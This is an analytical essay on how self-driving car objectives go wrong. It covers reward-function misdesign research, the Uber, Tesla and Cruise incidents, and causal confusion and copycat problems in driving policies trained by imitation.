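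The obvious fix is to raise the weight on collisions. To reduce the risk the planner accepts to save five seconds to 1 in 10 million, the weight has to rise from 1,000 to 50 million. But the planner multiplies that weight by an estimate from the prediction module, and small errors in the estimate now outweigh every other term. If the module gives a parked car a 1 in 100,000 chance of pulling out, driving past it carries a penalty of 500, the same as waiting about eight minutes, so the planner will choose any shorter wait instead. An engineer who sees this on a test drive might lower the weight, ignore probabilities below some threshold, or write an exception for parked cars. With each of these changes, the engineer makes a new judgement about acceptable risk in order to get the car moving.

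### Reward functions that favour crashing

In reinforcement learning, the formula is a reward that the system maximizes, whereas a planner minimizes a cost. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how well specialists write such rewards in 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train driving policies. They studied ten of the publications closely and usually had to write to the original researchers for details.

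One of the eight checks compares two imaginary trips. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it stays parked. Almost anyone would rate the second trip higher, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison scored the first higher.

The reward function published with the CARLA driving simulator shows how a hand-written objective can be misaligned. It gives one point for every metre of progress and a little for gaining speed. It deducts up to 2 points each for overlapping the other lane and the pavement, but at most 0.00002 for collision damage. Knox and colleagues calculate that on a one-kilometre route, a full trip earns 1,003 points, a crash halfway earns 501 and a parked car earns nothing. A car that crashes halfway misses the points for the rest of the route but loses almost nothing for the damage.

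The two remaining functions did rank the parked car above the crash, so the researchers asked how much crashing each would tolerate. They looked for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked come out equal. The stricter of the two, from a system called LeTS-Drive, charges 1 point per second of travel and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at v metres per second, which is not far from the invented planner above. With the system's average speed and a 40-metre route:

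    G(parked)  =  p · G(success)  +  (1 − p) · G(crash)
      −120     =  p · (−31.42)    +  (1 − p) · (−2342)

    p ≈ 0.962, or about 25 successful trips for each crash

Those trips are short, so this comes to one collision per 1.02 kilometres. (The paper's appendix gives the crash score as −515.71, which leaves out the speed term, but its values for p and the distance fit −2,342.) Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the collision rate of American drivers aged 16 or 17 who are over the legal alcohol limit. A policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as those drivers would be acceptable under the LeTS-Drive function, which was the strictest of the nine.

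| Check | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Does the function reward a style of driving instead of an outcome? | Clearly in 13 of 19 papers, arguably in 2 more |
| Does it rate a crash halfway above staying parked? | 7 of 9 |
| Does it tolerate more crashes than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old causes? | 9 of 9 |
| Did policies learn to exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic case; a racing car stayed in the middle of the track when a better line was available |
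| Did the researchers adjust the reward until the driving looked right? | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the problem's definition? | 9 of 10 |

The last two checks are for missing terms, such as passenger comfort, and for terms that count the same harm twice. The paper gives no totals for either check. One of the nine functions in the crash comparisons came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by road standards.

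The first check is for reward shaping, which means giving points for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving. Reward functions in the 13 papers gave points for staying near the lane centre, steering straight or overtaking, among other things, and one penalized having the turn signal on. These are all proxies for good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

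Measuring outcomes directly is difficult. Knox and colleagues tried to write a term for progress and began with the fraction of the route completed. Under that term, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores as well as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though the researchers would prefer the second for their own commutes.

They also suggest expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If we assume for illustration that a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, saving five seconds is worth just under three cents, which would justify a risk of death of about 1 in 420 million. This does not translate directly into a collision weight, because most collisions kill nobody, but it shows how far a round number like 1,000 may be from the values governments already use.

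### How much of this applies to planners

Knox and colleagues treat designing a reward and designing a planner's cost function as the same problem, and mathematically the two differ only in sign. However, they did not review any planner's cost function, and some of the worst numbers have an explanation specific to reinforcement learning. A system that learns by trial and error crashes often at first. If the penalty for each crash is very large, the system may learn never to move, so researchers have a reason to keep the penalty small. Knox and colleagues answer that researchers could start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves.

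Engineers who write a planner have no such reason, because the planner does not learn by crashing. They can also make it discard every trajectory with a predicted collision before it scores the others, so that saving time can never outweigh a predicted collision. A planner that looks a few seconds ahead also doesn't choose whether to make the trip, so the comparison between crashing and staying parked does not directly apply to it. The paper is therefore not evidence that commercial modular cars had objectives that favoured crashing.

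The finding about proxies applies much better. A planner that looks eight seconds ahead cannot predict how the trip will end, so its engineers need proxies for good driving, such as lane position. The penalty for time in the oncoming lane, which kept the car behind the double-parked van, is one such proxy, and Knox and colleagues include it in their list of shaping terms.

When engineers tune the weights of a hand-written objective by trial and error until the car drives well on their test routes, they fit the weights to those routes. The car then uses the same weights on streets where nobody has checked the result. This resembles the problem of distribution shift in learned systems, except that the engineers did the fitting by hand.

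Three well-documented cases show how written objectives and rules performed on real roads. In each case, better perception would have changed the outcome by a different amount than a better rule would have, which helps to distinguish capability failure from misspecification.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, outside a crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software classified her in the last seconds before the crash.

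| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
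| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore treated her as a new, stationary object each time, although she was walking steadily across the road. The software also assigned likely goals to objects. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, but it gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the crossing from her measured speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing in the middle of a block.

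The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a written rule delayed its response. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, although it gave her no alarm. If the car could still avoid the crash after the pause, it would brake up to those limits. If it couldn't, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

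The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds, within its limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph. If the limit on how quickly braking can build up had been raised from 5 to 20, as it later was by Uber, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Both figures ignore the extra time she would have had to get clear. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not rank competing commands. The Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly.

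The Tempe crash was mainly a capability failure. For more than four seconds, the system failed to identify the pedestrian and predict her path, and a correct prediction would have let the car stop without any emergency rule. The failure to expect jaywalkers was a design decision, but it was also a capability failure because it concerned how people behave rather than what the car should aim for. The braking rule was separately misspecified, because it penalized false alarms but gave no credit for hitting someone more slowly. In defence of Uber's engineers, the operator was supposed to handle emergencies, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. But the NTSB also concluded that the rule made testing on public roads riskier, and it criticized Uber's weak oversight of its operators.

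### The rolling stop, 2020 to 2022

Tesla's rolling stop was deliberate and involved no failure of perception. In October 2020, the company released a version of its Full Self-Driving beta that could pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, says that Tesla designed the function to do this under seven conditions. The driver had to have enabled it in the settings. The junction had to be an all-way stop, with a speed limit of 30 mph or less on every road. The car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph with a good view, and it must have detected no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition failed, the car would come to a complete stop.

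Many human drivers do much the same, and the conditions show that someone had considered safety. Tesla reported that it knew of no collisions or injuries. But the function broke the law by design, and Tesla accepted in its filing that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. Tesla told owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* that it had acted "proactively". According to the filing, Tesla met the regulator about the feature on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on the recall on 20 January. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla used a software update to switch the function off.

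Whether the rolling stop was a misspecification depends on the standard used. Tesla's engineers wanted a rolling stop and got one, so the code was correct by their standard. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the blueprint (the code) matched the wish (what the engineers wanted), and the problem was in the wish. Knox and colleagues offer a broader standard, under which a driving objective should reflect the interests of everyone it affects, including pedestrians, other drivers and the government. The objective was misspecified by that standard, and better cameras would only have helped the car carry it out more reliably.

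A year after removing the function, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the beta software. Fortune (2023) reported that the notice again listed not coming to a complete stop among the examples of unsafe behaviour around intersections. The notice's wording alone does not show whether the cause this time was missed signs, another rule or a badly chosen weight.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped on top of her. It then moved towards the side of the road, as it was programmed to do after certain collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet.

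Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the crash. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from the two reports and drew much harsher conclusions than Cruise did.

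After a minor collision, the car was programmed to reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. A stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard, so moving to the edge of the road is often sensible. After a serious frontal impact, the software was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there. But according to Cruise, the car classified the impact as a side collision and therefore pulled over. A map error also contributed, because the car didn't recognize that it was already in the outermost lane.

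The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began to move again 0.05 seconds later. Cruise's remote staff connected to it within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The car stopped again only because a wheel was slipping against her body and the software detected that it could no longer move accurately. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

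Cruise presents the misclassified impact as the root cause, which would make this a capability failure. That is a fair description of how the dragging started, since correct perception would have prevented it, but a different rule would also have prevented it, even with the same faulty perception. If the software had kept the car still after any contact with a possible pedestrian until a person had looked at the video, the mistake about the direction of the impact would have done no further harm. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Such a driver might have known no more than the car did about what was underneath, and would have stayed put because of that uncertainty.

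The pull-over rule was misspecified because it accounted for the danger of a car standing in a lane but not the danger of moving when someone might be underneath. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least an override from remote staff before moving again. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, as one would expect if part of the fault lay in the instructions.

The moments before the impact look more like a capability failure, although here too the sources disagree. Cruise said that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman. Koopman cites Exponent's finding that the car would have missed her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. He also notes that the car had earlier accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was walking across its lane in the crosswalk. A machine-learning prediction module had calculated that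 she would be out of the way in time, and she was. But California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A planner that scored only the predicted chance of a collision would have accelerated the same way. Cruise's cost function isn't public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it lacked a term for that law or gave the term too little weight.

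### What a written objective offered

After the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers knew which parts of the software to change. They removed the one-second pause, raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, and let the car brake hard to soften a crash it couldn't prevent. They also added crossing mid-block to the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian, and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car recognized the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time. But Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it already knew about, and a fix that works in one simulation may cause problems in other situations. Uber reported no rise in false alarms, but by then it had cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph.

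Tesla's repair was even simpler because the rolling stop was a separate function that an update could disable. Before the update, the regulator could discuss the function's exact operating conditions with the company. People can disagree about whether 5.6 mph is too fast, or whether 30 mph roads are quiet enough, because the limits are explicit. If a policy had learned rolling stops from recordings of human drivers, Tesla would have had no list of seven conditions to send to the regulator.

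A written objective also lets engineers find some faults without driving the car. Knox and colleagues used the formulas of the nine functions and a few assumptions about speed and distance to calculate the crash rates that the functions would allow. The same method shows that the planner at the start of this section would accept a 1 in 200 risk.

These advantages depend on someone reading the objective and recognizing the fault. The rolling stop was in customers' cars for about 15 months before the recall. Uber's engineers chose the action suppression rule deliberately, and the NTSB found that the company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager to assess the risks of its tests. Outsiders usually can't read the objective. The published version of Exponent's report on the Cruise crash has passages blacked out, and nine of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely left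 out some of the information needed to check them.

Reading the formula also doesn't reveal everything about how the car will behave, because the planner's decisions depend on what perception and prediction supply as well as on the weights. An engineer could have read every weight in the Tempe car's planner without learning that the car would treat a woman with a bicycle as a stationary object.

### Was driving "once safe"?

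Self-driving cars were largely free of one alignment problem, goal misgeneralization, until end-to-end training introduced it. A hand-written planner uses the same cost function on every street. The function may produce an absurd result at an unfamiliar junction, but it doesn't change. A policy trained on recordings, by contrast, may have learned any of several rules that fit the recordings equally well.

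Even this holds only for the planner. Many modular stacks contained learned modules, and Cruise's learned prediction of where a pedestrian would walk fed directly into its decision to accelerate. If such a module relies on a misleading cue, the planner will miscalculate the risk and act on the error, even when every weight in its cost function is what the engineers intended. The problem is more direct in stacks that learn the cost function itself from human driving, because the learned weights may reflect a proxy for the intended goal.

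Hand-written driving objectives could still be misspecified. Tesla's cars rolled through stop signs because engineers had programmed them to, and the Cruise car dragged a woman while carrying out a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. Neither failure required a learned goal. A hand-written planner can accurately pursue a bad objective, and better planning will not correct the objective.

These faults were limited to some extent. A planner that compares a modest number of trajectories over a few seconds has little room to exploit a bad formula, and its engineers see the most obvious failures in testing. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the 19 papers they reviewed, and suspected that most teams had adjusted their rewards until such behaviour disappeared. But this kind of testing catches frequent failures and can miss rare ones. Uber's action suppression rule mattered only when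 a collision was about a second away, and its fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The pull-over rule did its damage only with a person under the car.

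## Why does a network that copies drivers learn misleading cues?

A car waits at a red light for 30 seconds while a recorder stores ten frames a second. The driver brakes in the first 299 frames and accelerates in the 300th, when the light turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action predicts 299 of the 300 actions correctly, or 99.7 per cent. But if that policy drives the car, the car never leaves the junction, because the policy keeps repeating its own braking, whatever colour the light is.

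A policy that watches the light can score worse than one that repeats the previous action. Suppose the recording continues for a few more seconds, and the policy that watches the light reacts half a second later than the human did. It gets five frames wrong. The repeating policy gets only one wrong, because after the 300th frame the recorded driver's previous action is to accelerate, and repeating it is correct. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to match recorded actions, so the repeating policy gets the better score on this recording, even though it would never move a stopped car if it were driving.

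Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, use a similar scene to explain what they call the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's actions change little from one moment to the next and the policy can work out the previous action from its inputs. Driving usually meets the first condition. A policy that receives more than one camera frame probably meets the second, because the difference between two frames shows how the car is moving. The thirty seconds of video that Elluswamy described for Tesla's network show this motion in great detail.

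### More information, worse driving

Copying the last action is a common form of causal confusion, in which a policy mistakes a cue that accompanies an action for its cause. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine illustrate this in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the recordings closely, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the indicator is on, but the indicator stays off until the car brakes.

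In the recordings, a hazard makes the driver brake, and braking turns on the brake indicator. The indicator therefore predicts the driver's action in almost every frame of a stop except the first. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard as a hidden confounder, meaning an unobserved common cause of the braking and the indicator. Testing the network on more recordings of human drivers won't reveal that it mistakenly relies on the indicator, because the indicator works the same way in those recordings. The mistake appears only when the network's own actions control the indicator.

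De Haan and his co-authors make the difference precise by imagining that someone switches the indicator on by hand:

    what the recordings show:      p( brake | indicator is on )          high
    what the driver would do:      p( brake | do(indicator is on) )      no higher than usual

The "do" in the second line means that an outsider sets the indicator, so its usual link to braking no longer holds. A human driver would ignore the indicator in that case, but would brake if the outsider put a pedestrian in the road. A policy that relies only on real causes keeps working when its own driving creates situations that the expert's driving did not. Ordinary recordings contain no such interventions, so the network has to learn to tell real causes from misleading cues using whatever variety the recordings include.

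The researchers measured the effect in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. For each, they trained two versions of a policy on the same demonstrations and gave one version the previous action as an extra input, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. Both versions predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they had not seen. But the version given the previous action needed far more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never matched it. In Pong, it scored fewer points despite its lower prediction error.

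Wang and colleagues trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and gave only one of them a trace of the car's recent path. That policy predicted the recorded driving better than a policy without the trace, but it collided about twice as often and needed more than twice as many interventions. The size of the effect is uncertain because the number of collisions varied widely, with a mean of 6.49 and a spread of 5.72.

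### Cars that stop and do not start again

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a failure much like the one at the red light. The network saw one camera image at a time, so it had no earlier frames to copy from, but it also received the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary in the next frame, so the network learned to associate low speed with no acceleration. Once it had stopped, it sometimes did not start again. The researchers named this the inertia problem.

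The training data came from the CARLA simulator, where a program with access to the true positions of everything drove around a town and produced 100 hours of clean recordings. Versions of the network trained on different amounts of this data then drove 25 routes at each of three traffic levels. A trip failed if the car hit something or ran out of time. The hardest tests used a second town and unfamiliar weather.

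| In an unfamiliar town and weather | Trained on 10 hours | Trained on 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Trips completed, empty streets | 90.67% | 55.33% |
| Trips that ran out of time, empty streets | 4% | 42% |
| Trips completed, regular traffic | 56.67% | 42.67% |
| Trips that ran out of time, regular traffic | 6% | 28% |
| Red lights the car ran, empty streets | 64% | 78% |

With ten times as much data, the car hit fewer fixed objects on empty streets, but it got stuck more often and failed to arrive in time on 42 per cent of trips, even though it had no other vehicles to wait for. More data cut the share of red lights it ran from 47 to 27 per cent in the town where the policy had trained, but raised the share from 64 to 78 per cent in the new town and weather. Too much caution wouldn't explain that increase, and the policy's stopping seems to have had little to do with the lights.

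More data sometimes helped. In the new town with familiar weather, it raised the share of completed trips on empty streets from 66 to 72 per cent. Not every trip that ran out of time involved inertia. Codevilla and colleagues counted a case of inertia only if the car had stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out, and they report that such cases became more common with more data. Some of these stops may have begun with a misread traffic light, the likely cause of many similar stops in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*.

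Chance also affected how the network learned to drive. The team trained the same network twice on the same ten hours of recordings, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting numbers and the order of the examples. One version used the throttle more strongly and hit other vehicles more often. The other tended to stop even when nothing threatened it, and ran out of time more often.

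### How one mistake leads to the next

A driving policy's errors affect its next input. If it steers slightly too far left, the next input shows the road from a position that human drivers rarely occupy, so its next prediction is less reliable and may take the car further left. In most other uses of machine learning, such as labeling photographs, a wrong prediction does not affect the next input.

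Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how quickly such errors can build up. Suppose that a trip has H steps, that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the policy has a probability ε of choosing a wrong action at each step. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake and loses one point at every remaining step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) summarizes the argument by adding up the loss for each step at which the first mistake could happen:

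    expected loss  =  Σ  ε (1 − ε)^(t−1) · (H − t + 1)      for t = 1 to H
                   ≲  min { H, ε H² }

The first part of each term is the probability that the first mistake happens at step t, and the second is the number of steps then lost. For a one-minute trip with ten decisions a second, H is 600. If the policy makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions, the expected loss is about 18 steps, or 1.8 seconds of driving. On a two-minute trip, the loss is about 69 steps, nearly four times as much. If the policy could recover immediately from every mistake, the expected losses would be 0.06 and 0.12 steps.

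On real roads, a car that drifts by ten centimetres can usually steer back, but the policy has to know how, and careful human drivers seldom demonstrate it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced *DAgger*, a method that supplies the missing examples. The partly trained policy acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches, and training continues with those answers added. The number of mistakes then grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square, provided that single mistakes are easy to correct. For driving, the drawback is that an unfinished policy has to be allowed to get into dangerous situations, and de Haan and his co-authors point out that it may be impossible to put a human driver into them.

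For years, researchers expected plain behavioural cloning to fail on long tasks because of the squared term. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the squared term is not inevitable. Earlier researchers had counted wrong actions and assumed that each one could ruin the rest of the trip, whereas Foster and colleagues analysed the whole trip.

A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose that a policy would depart from the expert at some point on 1 trip in 100. The chance that it would nonetheless match the expert throughout 1,000 recorded trips is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. This chance is the same whether the trips last a minute or an hour. Longer trips give the policy more opportunities to go wrong, but they also give each recording more opportunities to expose it. With n recorded trips and a set Π of policies that training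 can choose from, the two bounds on expected loss are roughly:

    older analysis:            H² · log|Π| / n
    Foster and colleagues:     H  · log|Π| / n

The improvement requires training with the logarithmic loss, which imposes a large penalty when the policy gives a low probability to what the expert did. The network must also apply the same rule at every step and be able to represent the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues show that if the expert's actions vary at random, the squared term can return unless mistakes are easy to correct. Human drivers do vary, and they use information that a car's cameras may not capture. The theorem also assumes that the policy drives in the same environment that produced the recordings, so it does not apply in Codevilla's second town.

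Counting whole trips also reveals the copycat's failure at the red light, because it is wrong in only one frame in 300 but in every wait. A network that could represent the right rule and reached the lowest possible loss on enough recordings would therefore not be a copycat. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners see instability in behavioural cloning, and say that current theory is often too coarse to explain it.

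### Practising mistakes at Waymo

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tried to teach a policy to recover from mistakes without asking human drivers to make them. Their Waymo planner received a top-down drawing of the road, traffic lights and surrounding vehicles from a separate perception system. It learned from about 60 days of continuous human driving, but with imitation alone, the car could get stuck behind a parked vehicle or hit it.

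The drawing included a trail of the car's past positions. Bansal and colleagues warned that a network might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail showed the car already slowing down. This rule works in the recordings because the human driver has already begun to brake, but a car driving itself by the same rule would never start braking. They therefore erased the trail from half the training examples, leaving only the current position.

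The engineers also altered some recorded paths by moving the car up to half a metre in each direction, turning it by up to 60 degrees, and drawing a smooth path back to where the human had gone. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road. New terms in the loss penalized any overlap between the car and another object or the area outside the road. For a random half of the examples, training used only these new terms and ignored how closely the network matched the human. The engineers thus put part of a hand-written objective back into a learned planner, but applied it only in training.

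The team compared the versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each test. When the car started away from the centre of a curved lane, the version trained by imitation alone never recovered, while the final version always did. Near a parked car, the final version crashed in 10 per cent of the tests, some of which may have been impossible to pass, and the other versions crashed in about half. The final version did worse behind slow vehicles, where in two extreme cases it tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. The researchers also removed stop signs and other vehicles from scenes to see whether the car would still react as if they were there, and it behaved correctly in all these tests. The final version later drove a real car, though Bansal and colleagues said it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

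These results are good evidence that the altered paths and added penalties helped. They don't show how much erasing the trail helped, because the researchers erased it for every version they compared, including the one trained by imitation alone. Wen and colleagues later tried a similar method, randomly hiding information from earlier observations, on six simulated robot tasks. It did worse than ordinary cloning with history on five of them.

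### Removing the previous action

Wen and colleagues wanted the network to use past observations without relying on the shortcut. They first checked whether cloned policies copied their own earlier actions. They hid the speeds of the simulated robots' joints, so a policy needed at least two observations to infer how the robot was moving. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict from its earlier actions than the expert's were from its own. Some policies trained to copy a running robot never started to move.

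Their remedy adds a second network during training. This network learns to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, while the policy learns to produce features that make this prediction difficult. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs, because the next action is usually the same. The second network therefore also receives the correct next action, so the policy only learns to remove information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide.

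With this training and a further limit on how much information the features could carry, a one-legged hopping robot's score rose from 293 to 1,086, while the expert scored 1,780. A simulated humanoid's score rose only from 565 to 671, while its expert scored 4,963. Wen and colleagues also report that the gain was not significant when policies worked from images, the input that matters most for an end-to-end car.

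De Haan and his co-authors had proposed a more general method that doesn't require knowing the misleading cue in advance. They trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then looked for the right subset, either by asking an expert about situations where the subsets disagreed or by letting the policy act and measuring its reward. A set of n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets, so 20 inputs have about a million. The method also needs inputs that correspond to separate features of the scene, which a raw camera image doesn't provide. In Wen and colleagues' tests, it scored below their own method on all four tasks where it could run. *DAgger* with 1,000 expert queries did better still on several tasks, and brought a walking robot to 2,170 points, compared with the expert's 2,428.

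As a remedy specific to driving, Codevilla and colleagues trained their network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as to drive, so that it would learn visual signs of how fast a car should be moving, such as free space ahead. In the new town and weather, this raised the share of completed trips from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but the inertia problem still occurred.

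### Good predictions and bad driving

In each of these comparisons, the policy that matched its recordings better performed worse when it had to act:

| Setting | Closer match to the recordings | Better performance when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in Grand Theft Auto V, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* | With the car's past path: perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 0.834 against 0.989 | Without the past path: 3.38 collisions against 6.49 |
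| Waymo's planner, from Bansal and colleagues | Imitation alone: smaller distance from the human's path | With altered paths and penalties: recovered from every displacement, against none |
| Hopping robot, from Wen and colleagues | Ordinary cloning: error of 0.00089 against 0.00948 | Trained against a second network: 683 points against 293 |

The hopping robot's better policy had more than ten times the prediction error of the worse one. Open-loop testing, which compares a policy's predictions with a recording, can therefore rank two policies in the wrong order. In closed-loop testing, the policy's actions affect what happens next.

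Public benchmarks have had the same problem. For years, many researchers judged end-to-end systems on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, by how far the planned path was from the human driver's. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li et al., 2024) showed that a small network could come close to the leading systems without any camera images, using the car's own state, such as its speed and acceleration. Most of the recordings show simple driving, much of it straight ahead, so the car's present motion is a good guide to the next few seconds, and a system could do well on this test while hardly using its cameras.

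In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner and colleagues (2023) compared open-loop and closed-loop results on the nuPlan planning benchmark. A network that received only the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion was the best at predicting the human's path, even without information about other vehicles, but it drove poorly in simulation. A rule-based planner won the closed-loop tests. It generated a few paths along the centre line at different speeds and sideways positions, simulated each one, and picked the path with the best score. A version of this planner that added a learned prediction won the 2023 nuPlan challenge.

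The rule-based planner had some advantage, since it scored its paths on measures close to the benchmark's own. *PLUTO* (Cheng, Chen and Chen, 2024) later reported the first imitation-based planner to beat it in nuPlan's closed-loop tests. It did so only as a hybrid, with a final step that simulated the network's proposed paths and rescored them with hand-written rules. Planners on nuPlan also receive a list of tracked objects, so both results provide little evidence about systems that drive from camera images.

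### Whether more data solves it

The networks in these early experiments are now obsolete. Codevilla's network took in one small image and produced one set of controls, whereas current driving policies use video from several cameras and plan a path over the next few seconds. Similarly, the most popular robot policies can now represent several ways of doing a task, and they output a sequence of actions at a time. Developers also train on far more data, so the copycat and inertia problems might have been caused by small datasets.

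Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested that possibility with a simulated robot arm. They wrote programs that imitate human demonstrators, including their varied strategies and occasional mistakes, and could generate up to 200,000 steps of demonstration per second. The policy could therefore train on new examples constantly, with no fixed set to memorize. Policies given a history of recent states still matched the demonstrations more closely than policies without one, yet could perform worse. Park and Levine could not determine whether the policies were copying their last action or whether longer inputs were simply more likely to contain something unfamiliar.

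Park and Levine also found that a policy trained on a larger dataset could do slightly worse than one trained on a smaller dataset from the same source, even with a network four times the size. Codevilla and colleagues had attributed the decline in their own results to repetitive recordings, in which common behaviour crowded out rare reactions. Park and Levine's finding suggests that this explanation may be incomplete. But their drop was small, while Codevilla's was 35 percentage points, so repetitive data may still account for most of the larger drop.

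Predicting several actions together did help. On two tasks, policies that predicted one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that predicted 25 actions and carried them all out before taking another observation did much better. This seems to be partly because human-like movements follow a plan that a single observation doesn't reveal. The remedy suits a robot arm better than a car, because 25 actions took half a second in Park and Levine's simulator, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about seven metres in that time without a new observation.

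Another recent approach, *GABRIL* (2025), supplements the recorded actions with records of where human demonstrators were looking, and uses these to influence which parts of an image a network relies on. At the red light, a driver's glance at the lamp just before setting off would help separate the cause of the action from everything else in view. Gaze is an imperfect guide, since drivers also look at things that don't affect what they do. Other developers use reinforcement learning, which changes the training signal by letting a policy learn from the consequences of its actions.

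### How much of this is goal misgeneralization?

Causal confusion and goal misgeneralization both arise because recordings fit more than one rule. In an unusually clear example, Park and Levine gave several policies the same information and changed only the scale of the numbers, for instance by multiplying the position coordinates by ten. The policies had almost identical training errors, but their success at the task differed substantially because they behaved differently in situations the demonstrations had not covered.

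The copycat policy is wrong in only one recorded frame per wait, when the light turns green, but developers could give those frames more weight. More complete learning from the same data would correct this policy, but not the one in the empty-junction example that stops only when other cars do, because that one already fits every recorded frame.

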